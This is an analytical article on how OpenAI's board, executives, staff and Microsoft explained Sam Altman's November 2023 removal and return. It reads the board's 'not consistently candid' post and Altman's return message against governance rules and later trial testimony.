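# OpenAI's statements on Sam Altman's removal and return, November 17–29, 2023

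## Who governed OpenAI, and what happened between November 16 and 29, 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday, November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced on its blog that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was leaving because the board of directors had found that he was not "consistently candid" with it. On November 29, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* (Altman and Taylor, 2023), published on the same blog, confirmed that Altman was chief executive again. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, now chaired the board, and only one of the four directors who had removed Altman was still on it.

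Between the two posts, the board, OpenAI's executives, its staff and Microsoft issued shorter messages, most of them on the social network X or inside the company. To understand these statements, readers need to know who had authority over whom at OpenAI in 2023, which was an unusual arrangement, and the order of events over a long weekend in which the situation changed direction several times. Parts of that sequence became public only in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI reached a jury and the court released exhibits and testimony.

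### The nonprofit and the company beneath it

OpenAI's founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware in December 2015 as a charitable nonprofit without shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation barred it from passing income to any private person. In 2019 the organisation restructured to raise capital from investors. In 2023, the nonprofit controlled a for-profit company, which in turn controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the commercial business. A holding company owned by employees and investors held most of that business, and Microsoft held a minority stake. The business was "capped-profit", meaning that an investor's return had a ceiling and anything above it went to the nonprofit.

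The people who owned the business did not run it. Fortune (2023), which reviewed a map of the corporate structure from late 2022, reported that the nonprofit had full governance rights over the holding company. A term sheet that Altman emailed to Musk in August 2018 warned investors of this, according to *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Hayden Field's running list of trial exhibits for The Verge. The term sheet advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation" and stipulated that the directors owed their fiduciary duties, meaning their legal obligation to act in another party's interest, only to the nonprofit.

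Microsoft had the most money at stake, about $13 billion by November 2023. As the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out, an investor of that size would normally ask for and get a board seat, but Microsoft had none. It had no vote on who ran the company and no right to advance notice. It got one minute's warning of Altman's removal, according to *OpenAI*, a chronology the blogger Zvi compiled on November 20, 2023. Microsoft did have practical leverage, because OpenAI's models ran on its computers. In an article on what investors could do about the removal, Fortune (2023) called the threat to withhold that computing power a bigger trump card than any future funding.

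### The six directors

On the morning of November 16, the nonprofit's board had six directors. Three worked for OpenAI, and the other three were independent, meaning they were not employees.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Employee or independent | Signed on November 16 | Seat on the initial board of November 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Employee | No | No |
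| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | Employee | No | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Employee | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Independent | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Independent | Yes | No |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Independent | Yes | No |

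The board was split evenly between three independent directors and three employees, so the independent directors needed the support of one of Altman's colleagues to remove him. Sutskever joined them. In his October 2025 deposition, reproduced in part in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirmed that he had discussed Altman only with the independent directors, and that he had sent his 52-page memo on Altman's conduct to those three rather than to the full board.

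The even split was recent. The board had nine directors at the start of 2023, but three outsiders left that year: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist who had been Musk's chief of staff; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. According to the BBC, directors who left OpenAI's board over the years often cited conflicts of interest. The board had not filled the three seats by November, so D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever made up a majority of the six remaining directors. On a board of nine, they would have needed a fifth vote, and whoever they approached might have told Altman.

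Whether directors held equity in OpenAI bears on how free the board was of commercial interest. In its November 17 post, OpenAI said that the independent directors held none. Fortune reported that nobody on the board could hold a financial interest in OpenAI, which seems too broad. At Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyer asked him about the equity he had in OpenAI at the time of the removal, and Sutskever's lawyer objected only to his stating the amount.

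### The power to remove a director and a chief executive

The nonprofit's governance rules were in its bylaws, adopted in January 2016. The bylaws are public because OpenAI had to file them with California's attorney general, as an attachment to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the bylaws, the directors managed the organisation as its board and were also its only "members", a role that in this sort of nonprofit resembles that of shareholders. Directors became members when they were elected and stopped being members when they left the board.

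The two capacities came with different powers and procedures. Only the members could elect directors, and they could remove one at any time, with or without cause. They could do so in writing, without a meeting, a vote or prior notice, if enough of them signed to pass the motion at a meeting of all members. With six members, that meant four signatures.

Dismissing a chief executive was up to the board, which could also act without cause but had a slower procedure. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post. The board could act without a meeting only if every director consented in writing. While Altman and Brockman remained directors, the other four could not dismiss Altman as chief executive without either notifying both men in advance or obtaining their written consent.

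According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document on November 16 that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Field doesn't explain the procedure, but the bylaws suggest how four people could do all of this in a day. They would first have acted as members, by majority, to remove Altman and Brockman from the board. As the only remaining directors, the four could then have dismissed Altman as an officer and appointed Murati by written consent, which had to be unanimous.

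This reconstruction assumes that the relevant articles of the 2016 bylaws still applied in 2023, although some of the bylaws had evidently changed or fallen out of use by then. They capped the board at seven directors, but nine were serving in early 2023. They also made the president the chief executive, but in 2023 Brockman was president and Altman was chief executive. The founding documents were also inconsistent with each other. The certificate of incorporation of December 2015 said the corporation would have no members, but the bylaws adopted a few weeks later made every director a member. These discrepancies are not strong evidence that the removal was irregular, but they do mean that the filed bylaws are only a guide to the board's powers in 2023.

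Because only the members could elect directors, nobody outside the board could replace it. Investors, executives and staff who wanted Altman back therefore had to persuade the remaining directors to appoint their own successors and resign, and their efforts from November 18 onward aimed at this.

### Chronology

Times are Pacific. Each entry ends with the public statement that accompanied the event, if there was one, and the place where it appeared.

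- Thursday, November 16. Four of the six directors signed the document removing Altman. They told Murati that night and, as far as Zvi could establish, nobody else. Public statement: none.
- Friday, November 17, around noon. The board informed Altman in a video call from which it left out Brockman, its own chair. Within about half an hour OpenAI announced the removal, Murati's appointment as interim chief executive and Brockman's loss of the chair. Public statement: company blog.
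- Friday, November 17, later that day. Brockman, who under the announcement was to stay on as an employee, resigned, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry, resigned too. Public statement: Brockman's own, on X. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported it the next morning.
- Saturday, November 18. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff about the removal. Public statement: none; this was an internal memo, which Axios obtained and Fortune (2023) quoted.
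- Saturday and Sunday, November 18–19. Altman's supporters gave the board a deadline of 5 p.m. on each day to resign, and the board let both pass. Altman came to OpenAI's offices on the Sunday with a visitor's pass. Public statement: none from the board; Altman posted a photograph of himself with the pass on X.
- Sunday, November 19, late evening. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place. It also issued a short defence of its decision. Public statement: Shear's own, on X; the board's defence seems to have gone to staff.
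- Sunday, November 19, just before midnight. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Microsoft also assured OpenAI's employees that there would be jobs for all of them. Public statement: Nadella's, on X.
- Monday, November 20. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the removal. Most of OpenAI's employees, Sutskever and Murati included, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Public statement: Sutskever's, on X; the letter was addressed to the board, and its text circulated the same day.
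- Tuesday, November 21, late evening. OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, with an initial board of Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Public statement: the company's account on X.
- Wednesday, November 29. Altman formally returned as chief executive, Murati went back to her post as chief technology officer and the initial board took over. Microsoft was to have a non-voting observer, someone who may attend board meetings but has no vote. Public statement: company blog, in the form of two messages to staff.

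Published accounts differ on a few of these entries, mostly because they were written at different times. Zvi first recorded that 505 of 770 employees had signed the employees' letter, and then a claim of about 650. The Irish Times (2023) gave 97 per cent by the end of Monday, or roughly 747 people, and Field, writing in 2026, gives more than 750 "within days". These figures are compatible if employees kept signing the letter. The agreement in principle has two dates because of time zones. It came late on Tuesday in California, and DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023), published in Germany, dates it to Wednesday.

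It is less certain where the board's Sunday night defence appeared. Field describes it as a statement the board issued that day, and Murati texted Nadella that she would not sign it. But Zvi, who was collecting public statements as they appeared, wrote on Monday that the board had said nothing publicly beyond its original announcement and some remarks by Sutskever about whether the removal was a coup. Most likely, the board addressed the statement to employees, and reporters then obtained it.

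OpenAI's blog appears to have carried nothing about the crisis between November 17 and November 29, not even Shear's appointment. OpenAI announced the agreement in principle on X, according to DW and 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. For twelve days, then, the blog's most recent post about who led the company was the removal announcement, which named Murati, whom the board replaced after two days. Shear seems to have first appeared on the blog on November 29, as "Emmett", in a list of people Altman thanked.

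## The November 17 post, sentence by sentence

From November 17 to 29, the only explanation on OpenAI's blog for Altman's removal was 45 words long. It appeared in an unsigned post of fewer than 500 words, titled "OpenAI announces leadership transition". The line below the title put Murati's appointment before the words "Sam Altman departs the company".

The board consistently described Altman's removal as a departure. It announced in the first paragraph that he "will depart as CEO and leave the board of directors", later referred to his "departure", and never wrote that it had removed, dismissed or fired him. The future tense is also odd, because four directors had signed the document ending his employment the day before. Journalists immediately used more direct verbs. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, wrote that Altman "was fired", and the Associated Press, in Michigan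 Public's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman for lack of candor with company* (2023), reported that OpenAI said it had "pushed out" its co-founder. Three days after the post, in the letter that Field quotes, OpenAI's employees also told the board that it had "terminated" Altman and "removed" Brockman.

Companies often announce dismissals in soft language, and a board that wanted calm had reason to do so. This post was unusual because it combined soft language with a public accusation. Without the two sentences containing the accusation, a reader would think the post described an agreed handover.

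### Murati and the "seamless transition"

The paragraph on Murati comes before the one that gives the reason for Altman's removal and is twice as long. The board called her "uniquely qualified", citing her five years in OpenAI's leadership and her experience in AI governance and policy. It said she already led the company's "research, product, and safety functions". The post uses the word "safety" only in that phrase and in a near-repetition of it later, both times to describe Murati's job.

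The board expected "a seamless transition" under Murati while it searched for a permanent chief executive. It had given her less than 24 hours to prepare, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that she had sounded "like she had been run over by a truck".

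According to Field's account of Toner's testimony, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati failed to see that her own support would have done much to legitimize it. On Friday the board declared "the utmost confidence" in Murati's ability to lead OpenAI through the transition, and on Sunday night it replaced her. Her name was the first on the employees' letter. In her deposition, Murati described OpenAI after the firing as "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, The Verge, 2026).

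The forecast was badly wrong, but at least one director seems to have believed it. Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition that he had not expected employees to cheer the removal or to feel strongly about it either way. By the end of that weekend, Scott was describing a "whole horde" of employees who had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign.

The line under the title also described a search for a permanent successor as "underway". As far as is known, the directors had told only Murati of their plan, so any search by Friday noon is unlikely to have gone beyond the four of them. Over the weekend they discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI employees, and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified that this was "worth considering among our set of difficult options", as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from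 the trial. Sutskever, who opposed the merger, said the talks were extremely brief. On Sunday the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Shear.

### "Not consistently candid"

The board explained its decision in two sentences. In the first, it wrote that Altman's departure followed "a deliberative review process", which concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this was hindering the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". In the second, it wrote that it "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI".

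The post alleged a lack of candour, which covers outright lies, half-truths and silence about things the board ought to have known. The wording does not commit the directors to any of these. Sutskever's memo was blunter. According to Fortune (2026), he confirmed at the trial in May 2026 that it accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The post's phrase "not consistently" implies that Altman was sometimes candid and that the problem recurred. This fits Toner's testimony, reported by Robertson and colleagues, that a "pattern of behavior" led to the firing rather than any single act.

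The board said Altman had been less than candid with the board itself. It made no claim about what he had told others, such as investors, employees, customers or regulators. The only harm it named was to its own work. Read literally, this is a complaint about oversight, because directors cannot supervise a chief executive if they cannot rely on what he tells them. Toner was plainer on a podcast in May 2024, saying in remarks quoted by Gizmodo that all four directors had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

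The board gave no example, date or subject on which Altman had misled it. It neither alleged nor ruled out a crime, financial wrongdoing or a safety failure. OpenAI declined that day to tell the Associated Press what the alleged lack of candour concerned. The new board later ruled out some possible reasons. In a statement reported by PYMNTS, Taylor said the WilmerHale review had found that the directors did not act out of concern about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners.

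### The "deliberative review process"

The directors did deliberate, in several steps and more than one conversation. Sutskever testified that after his talks with the independent directors, D'Angelo or all three of them asked him for supporting screenshots, and that he wrote the memo in response. He said he had been "pretty careful" with it. Toner also traced the firing to a conversation that Sutskever had sought. According to Field, she testified that what Sutskever and Murati told the directors had materially advanced the directors' existing concerns. The testimony is less clear on how long this took. Sutskever could not recall when he received the request for the memo. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not seemed feasible until several directors left the board.

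The phrase "review process" suggests more than discussion. Most readers would assume that someone questioned the people involved and checked the evidence, but there is little sign that the board did this.

Much of the memo relied on what Murati had told Sutskever, and most or all of its screenshots came from her. It named other people who might know about the incidents and in places suggested that the board talk to them. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to several of them, including Lightcap, the senior OpenAI lawyer Jason Kwon, and Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. Asked why not, he said that it "didn't occur" to him. He recalled no discussion with the other directors about approaching any of them. He did not know whether anyone had followed up on the memo's suggestions, so another director could have done so without his knowledge. He said he still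 considered secondhand knowledge useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation".

According to Field and Lopatto's account of Toner's deposition, neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side, and the board did not pull either man's personnel file or take input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

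When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever to assess the process, he answered, "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed", and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". His answer needs some discounting, because OpenAI was a defendant with an interest in making the old board look careless, and Sutskever still held a stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Murati also has reasons to distance herself from a decision that relied so heavily on her material. But Sutskever was criticising a process he had helped to run, and the most damaging details come from Toner, who has continued to defend the firing.

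For comparison, WilmerHale's lawyers held dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents in their fuller review, Fortune (2024) reported when it ended. The four directors could not have done anything on that scale without Altman finding out, and they were determined to keep it from him. It is therefore fair to call what they did "deliberative," but "review process" overstates it.

### The board's description of itself

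After the accusation, the post quotes a statement from the board that contains no accusation. The directors restated OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all humanity", and thanked "Sam" (he is "Mr. Altman" in the sentence that accuses him) for his contributions to the company's founding and growth. They then wrote that "new leadership is necessary as we move forward", without saying why.

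The post next lists the four remaining directors. It gives no vote count and does not state that all four had signed. Brockman's absence from the list is the only indication that he had lost his seat. The post describes him as "stepping down as chairman of the board" and remaining in his role at the company, "reporting to the CEO", so a reader could easily have concluded that he had given up the chair but stayed on as a director. He quit within hours, writing on X, "based on today's news, i quit". The board had kept its plan from him until that day, and nothing in the testimony suggests that he had agreed to the arrangement before the directors settled on it.

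In the closing paragraph, the board wrote that "the majority of the board is independent". This was true when the post was published, since three of the four directors were independent, but the removals had created that majority. The next clause, on equity, covers only those three directors and so does not mention Sutskever's stake.

The last sentence contrasts OpenAI's "dramatic growth" with the board's "fundamental governance responsibility" to advance the mission and preserve the principles of the Charter. In the Charter, a short document from 2018, OpenAI committed itself to broadly shared benefits and long-term safety, and declared that its primary duty was to humanity. The post's last sentence is the closest the board came to a justification. The board seems to imply that the directors are responsible for the mission, need accurate information to fulfil that responsibility, and were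 not getting it from Altman. But it put the mission and the lack of candour in separate paragraphs and left readers to connect them. Readers could also take the contrast between growth and duty to mean that Altman had been pushing commerce at the expense of safety.

The post does not mention Microsoft, customers or any other business partner. The closest the board came was noting that OpenAI had restructured in 2019 so that it could raise capital. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7 per cent that Friday, a loss Robison put at nearly $47 billion in market value. Nadella announced on X that the partnership would continue and that Microsoft was committed "to Mira and the team".

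### How the board prepared and delivered the announcement

Accounts of the trial do not identify who drafted the post. The board told Altman he was being removed at noon, and according to GeekWire the post went live immediately, so it must have been written before he knew. Robison's article on the post is timestamped 12:40 p.m. Pacific, and an all-hands meeting followed at 2 p.m.

GeekWire found that Murati, rather than any of the directors, called Nadella and Scott about the decision 10 to 15 minutes before the board spoke to Altman. That is more than the one minute's notice in Zvi's chronology, but still far too little for Microsoft to influence the decision or prepare a response.

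In testimony on May 12, 2026, which Lopatto and Field (2026) covered live for The Verge, Altman gave his own account of the call. He said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why. He recalled warning them that a blog announcement would cause chaos and was "a terrible way to execute" the decision, and said they replied that it was too late to stop it. Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from two and a half years earlier, and he had an interest in remembering a warning that proved right. Still, his claim that he heard only the one phrase is plausible, since the board gave the public no more than that either. If the post was ready to publish, nothing he said on the call was going to change the outcome.

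The directors have explained the secrecy. Toner said on the 2024 podcast, as Lawler reported in The Verge, that once they had decided on a new chief executive, they believed they had to act without Altman's knowledge, because he would work against the plan if he suspected it. Sutskever similarly testified under oath that he kept his memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, which was reasonable given that the board was evenly split.

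The need for secrecy does not explain why the post was so brief, because by noon on Friday the decision had taken effect and there was no longer a plan to hide. The directors have said less about why they gave so little detail, so their reasons must partly be inferred. Toner said on the podcast that Altman could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any individual case. If the case against him was a long series of small things, one or two published examples might have looked trivial. Examples could also have exposed Murati as a source on the day the board was asking the staff to follow her. Toner later complained that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision, which suggests that the directors had left that disclosure to her.

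The post's vagueness led to speculation within hours. Robison described the post as a "vague insinuation of some kind of deceitfulness" and reported speculation all over X. Eric Newcomer, who writes a technology newsletter, said everyone wanted to know how much money OpenAI was burning. Reed Albergotti of Semafor reported that Altman had been raising a separate venture fund, though he could not say whether it was connected. The journalist Kara Swisher heard that the cause was a "misalignment" between the profit and nonprofit camps. The board's sentence ruled out none of these theories.

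People also began to doubt the directors. Fortune (2024) later wrote that the lack of clear reasoning made Altman look like a man wronged by "a bunch of clumsy amateurs". The directors most needed to convince OpenAI's executives and staff, who could leave and take the company's value with them. These employees had the same 45 words as everyone else, and they began asking for more at the all-hands meeting and over the weekend.

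## The explanations of November 18–22 and the November 29 post

On the morning of Saturday, November 18, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave staff the first fuller explanation of the decision to remove Altman, in which he had taken no part. He wrote in a memo that OpenAI's leaders had held "multiple conversations with the board" to understand its reasons. He said the decision was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and called it a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed the memo in full.

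If Lightcap was right, most of the theories that had circulated since Friday were wrong. But he also changed the accusation from a lack of candour, for which the board had blamed Altman, to a breakdown in communication, which need not be either side's fault. His denial of malfeasance also depends on how the word is defined, since a chief executive who repeatedly misleads his directors has arguably committed it. He introduced the denial with "We can say definitively", which was strong language given that, by his own account, he was still in talks with the board.

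He also wrote that Friday's announcement "took us all by surprise", but Murati, whom he went on to support as chief executive, had known since Thursday night.

### The board's memo of November 19

The directors gave their own account on Sunday night in a memo to staff that all four signed. They wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times report.

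The word "behavior" was new. On Friday the board had complained only about Altman's communications with it. Now the directors implied that his conduct was a problem too, though they still cited no incidents. They also came closer to calling him dishonest, writing that any chief executive must be "honest and transparent" with the board. The November 17 post had left readers to connect the lack of candour to OpenAI's mission, but the directors now made that connection themselves, writing that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission".

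This contradicts Lightcap's version, because the directors blamed Altman alone. Their claim to stand "firmly" by the decision is also hard to reconcile with the weekend's negotiations. Field quotes text messages from that night in which Altman asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He may have read too much into their willingness to talk, but they had at least discussed his return.

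Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this". Field infers that she meant the board's memo, which seems likely but is not certain. Even if Field is right, the refusal reveals little about whether Murati thought the accusation was true, because the directors were replacing her that same night. They said her replacement, Shear, had a "unique mix of skills, expertise and relationships". Murati has since stood by what she told the board. "Everything I shared was accurate," she told Farrow and Marantz for their New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026).

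### Shear's account

Shear published a statement on X at about 1 a.m. on Monday, which Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduced. In a postscript, he said he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. He wrote that the directors "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He also said he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

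Like Lightcap, Shear was passing on what directors had told him and said only what the reason was not. His denial is narrower and has held up better. Murati texted Altman that night that the directors did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed Sutskever's memos, report that Sutskever accused Altman of deceiving executives and directors about internal safety protocols. Both the text and the accusation are compatible with Shear's wording if the directors did not object to a particular safety policy but did not trust Altman to tell them the truth about safety and other matters. They are harder to reconcile with Lightcap's claim that the decision had nothing to do with "anything related to" safety practices.

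Shear also criticised the board that had just hired him, writing that the process and communications around the removal had been "handled very badly" and had "seriously damaged our trust". The first item in his 30-day plan was to hire an independent investigator to examine "the entire process leading up to this point" and "generate a full report". He was open to "significant governance changes" if what he learned called for them.

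It is unclear how much evidence the board showed Shear. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, he threatened to resign unless the directors provided evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. He may have taken the job based on a spoken explanation and then found that he needed more than that to defend it.

### The employees' letter and Sutskever's regret

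OpenAI's executives had been making the same demand. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Murati and others told the directors at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes.

"Despite many requests for specific facts for your allegations," employees told the board in their letter of November 20, "you have never provided any written evidence." Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the passage. The employees also accused the directors of incompetence and of negotiating in bad faith. They did not argue that Altman had been candid, and most of them could not have known whether he had been.

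The letter had 747 signatures by the end of Monday, according to people with direct knowledge cited in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report reprinted by The Irish Times. The published version had 599 names, Silicon Republic reported.

Written evidence did exist, and two of the signatories, Sutskever and Murati, knew it well from their part in the 52-page memo. The night before the letter came out, Murati had also told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". The letter's complaint may still have been literally accurate, if the board had given the executives nothing on paper. It was also reasonable for the hundreds of employees who knew nothing of the memo to make it. But it gave the public the impression that the board had no documented case.

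The same day, Sutskever wrote on X, in a post quoted by Fortune (2023), "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He said he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. The night before, he had signed the memo standing by the removal and, Axios reported, told the company about Shear's appointment.

Sutskever's post expressed regret for taking part in Altman's removal and for the damage that followed. It did not withdraw any claim about Altman, though many people took it as a retraction. His regret is consistent with still believing the contents of his memo, and his later testimony that he had long been considering Altman's removal supports this reading. The post mattered politically because it left three directors defending a decision that had needed four.

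Late on Monday Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, told staff in another internal memo that the company was in "intense discussions" to unify it. She gave no reasons for the removal. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced on X, in a message that 404 Media reproduced, "an agreement in principle for Sam to return to OpenAI as CEO" under a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. The company said the parties were "collaborating to figure out the details". It also gave no reasons for the removal and did not mention an investigation, although Farrow and Marantz report that the departing directors had made one a condition of leaving. The directors wanted it to cover allegations that Altman had set executives against one another and concealed financial entanglements.

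### Altman's message of November 29

Bloomberg's headline on the November 29 post was *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023). Altman did not use the word "reinstated". He wrote, "I am returning to OpenAI as CEO," and the board had written twelve days earlier that he would "depart". A reader who knew only the two posts could conclude that he had simply left and come back.

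Most of his message consists of thanks, and he named 35 people in it. He thanked Toner and McCauley for "investing a huge amount of effort in this process", and all three independent directors for "working with us to come to this solution". He did not mention that they had fired him. He came closest when he wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and harboured "zero ill will" towards him, which suggests a cause for ill will that he did not state. He wrote that Sutskever would leave the board and that the two of them were "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI", but he did not promise that Sutskever would keep his job.

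Altman made two factual claims that can be at least partly checked. One was "We didn't lose a single employee." Brockman, Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry had all resigned on November 17, so the claim holds only if it means that everyone who left had returned by the end. Altman acknowledged the departures a few lines earlier, when he wrote that the three researchers "have rejoined". The claim is plausible in that sense, and published accounts of the crisis do not appear to name anyone who left for good in those twelve days.

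He also claimed that OpenAI "did not lose a single customer". The Financial Times had reported on November 20 that rival AI companies, including Anthropic and Cohere, were getting more enquiries from OpenAI customers who wanted a backup. This doesn't refute Altman, because a customer can sign up with a second supplier without leaving OpenAI. But he offered no figures and did not define a customer. OpenAI had so many paying subscribers that the claim can hardly be literally true of individuals. He probably meant business accounts, but nobody outside OpenAI could verify the claim for those either.

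Altman listed three priorities. The first, which he would pursue with Murati, covered research and "our full-stack safety efforts, which have always been critical to our work". The second was to improve products and serve customers. The third was for Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to build out the board, improve OpenAI's governance and oversee "an independent review of recent events". He wrote that he looked forward to "working closely with them on these crucial steps", which included an inquiry into his own removal. He probably meant only to sound cooperative, but the subject of an independent review does not normally work closely with the people overseeing it.

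### Taylor's message, and what neither man wrote

Taylor, writing more formally on behalf of the board, promised a "qualified, diverse Board" with experience "from technology to safety to policy" and a non-voting observer for Microsoft. He also promised "an independent committee of the Board to oversee a review of the recent events" and improvements to governance so that "all stakeholders" could trust OpenAI to "continue to thrive".

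Taylor listed the stakeholders as users, customers, employees, partners and community members. The old board had described whom it served differently, invoking the Charter and its duty to humanity. Taylor repeated the mission of benefiting "all of humanity", but his governance reforms were meant to secure the stakeholders' trust that OpenAI would prosper.

Neither Taylor nor Altman mentioned the Charter or the nonprofit in the November 29 post, so someone who learned about OpenAI from it would not know that a charity controlled OpenAI. Taylor signed as "Chair, OpenAI". On November 17 the board had introduced itself in the first sentence as the board of "OpenAI, Inc., the 501(c)(3)", the American tax category for charities. The legal structure had not changed between the two posts, and a message to staff did not need to describe it.

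Altman and Taylor also gave no reason for the removal. They neither repeated nor withdrew the charge that Altman had not been candid, so OpenAI's blog now carried both the accusation and a message from Altman, posted twelve days later, that did not address it. Their silence was defensible while a review was pending, and the board gave that explanation when reporters asked for more in December, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). But it left the review as the only way the public might get an answer, and neither man promised to publish the findings, although Shear had promised "a full report" nine days before their post.

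The phrase "recent events" also left unclear whether the review would cover Altman's conduct, which the departing directors wanted investigated, or the board's conduct in removing him, which had angered the staff.

### The committee that oversaw the review

On December 8 Taylor updated the post to say that the committee consisted of himself and Summers. He prefaced this with "As previously stated", although neither message of November 29 had named the members. After interviewing several law firms, the two had chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale to conduct the review, which Taylor expected to be "effective and timely". He again did not commit to publishing the review.

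There is a reasonable case that the two men were independent. They had never worked for OpenAI and had taken no part in the firing. D'Angelo, who had signed the removal document and would have been judging his own decision, was not on the committee. The outgoing directors accepted the new board as part of the settlement, even if under pressure. Summers in particular does not seem to have been an ally picked by Altman. In a text thread of November 21 that GeekWire reported from the trial, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "so mercurial" and "too risky a proposition". Altman replied that he would accept Summers given where things stood, and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

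The case against them starts with Altman's part in choosing them. Farrow and Marantz quote a text in which Altman proposed to Nadella a board of "bret, larry summers, adam", with himself as chief executive, "and then bret handles the investigation". Whatever compromises led to that proposal, Altman was helping to decide who would investigate him. McCauley later testified that when the old board had considered Taylor for a seat, she had worried about his deference to Altman.

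The November 29 post adds to these doubts. Altman thanked Taylor and Summers for having "put their lives on hold" to "support the mission", and thanked Brian Chesky in the same sentence. Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, had advised Altman throughout the crisis and passed criticism of the board to a journalist. Before the review had begun, Taylor wrote that the board was "thrilled" to have Altman, Murati and Brockman back together leading the company. If the review had gone badly for Altman, the new directors would have had to undo the arrangement that brought them to the board.

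The committee was independent of OpenAI's management and of the original decision, but it had a stake in the outcome. The WilmerHale lawyers may still have reached the right conclusion, but the committee's stake made publication more important, because outsiders who could not rely on its distance from Altman needed to see the evidence. OpenAI released only a summary in March 2024. Zvi goes much further in *OpenAI #16* and calls the investigation "mostly fake".

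### The two posts side by side

| | November 17 | November 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The nonprofit board, in an unsigned company post | Altman and Taylor, in signed messages to staff |
| Reason given for the removal | Altman was "not consistently candid" with the board, which had lost confidence in him | None |
| Duty invoked | To advance the mission and preserve the principles of the Charter | To serve the mission and earn the trust of "all stakeholders" |
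| Safety | Only as one of Murati's responsibilities | Part of Altman's first priority, and a field the new board should cover |
| Microsoft | Absent | Thanked as a partner and given a non-voting observer |
| Next steps | A formal search for a permanent chief executive | A larger board, governance changes and a review |

### What became of the promises

In March 2024 the board added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman regained his seat at the same time, a possibility neither he nor Taylor had mentioned in November. None of the three new members was known for work on AI safety, despite Taylor's description of the board he wanted.

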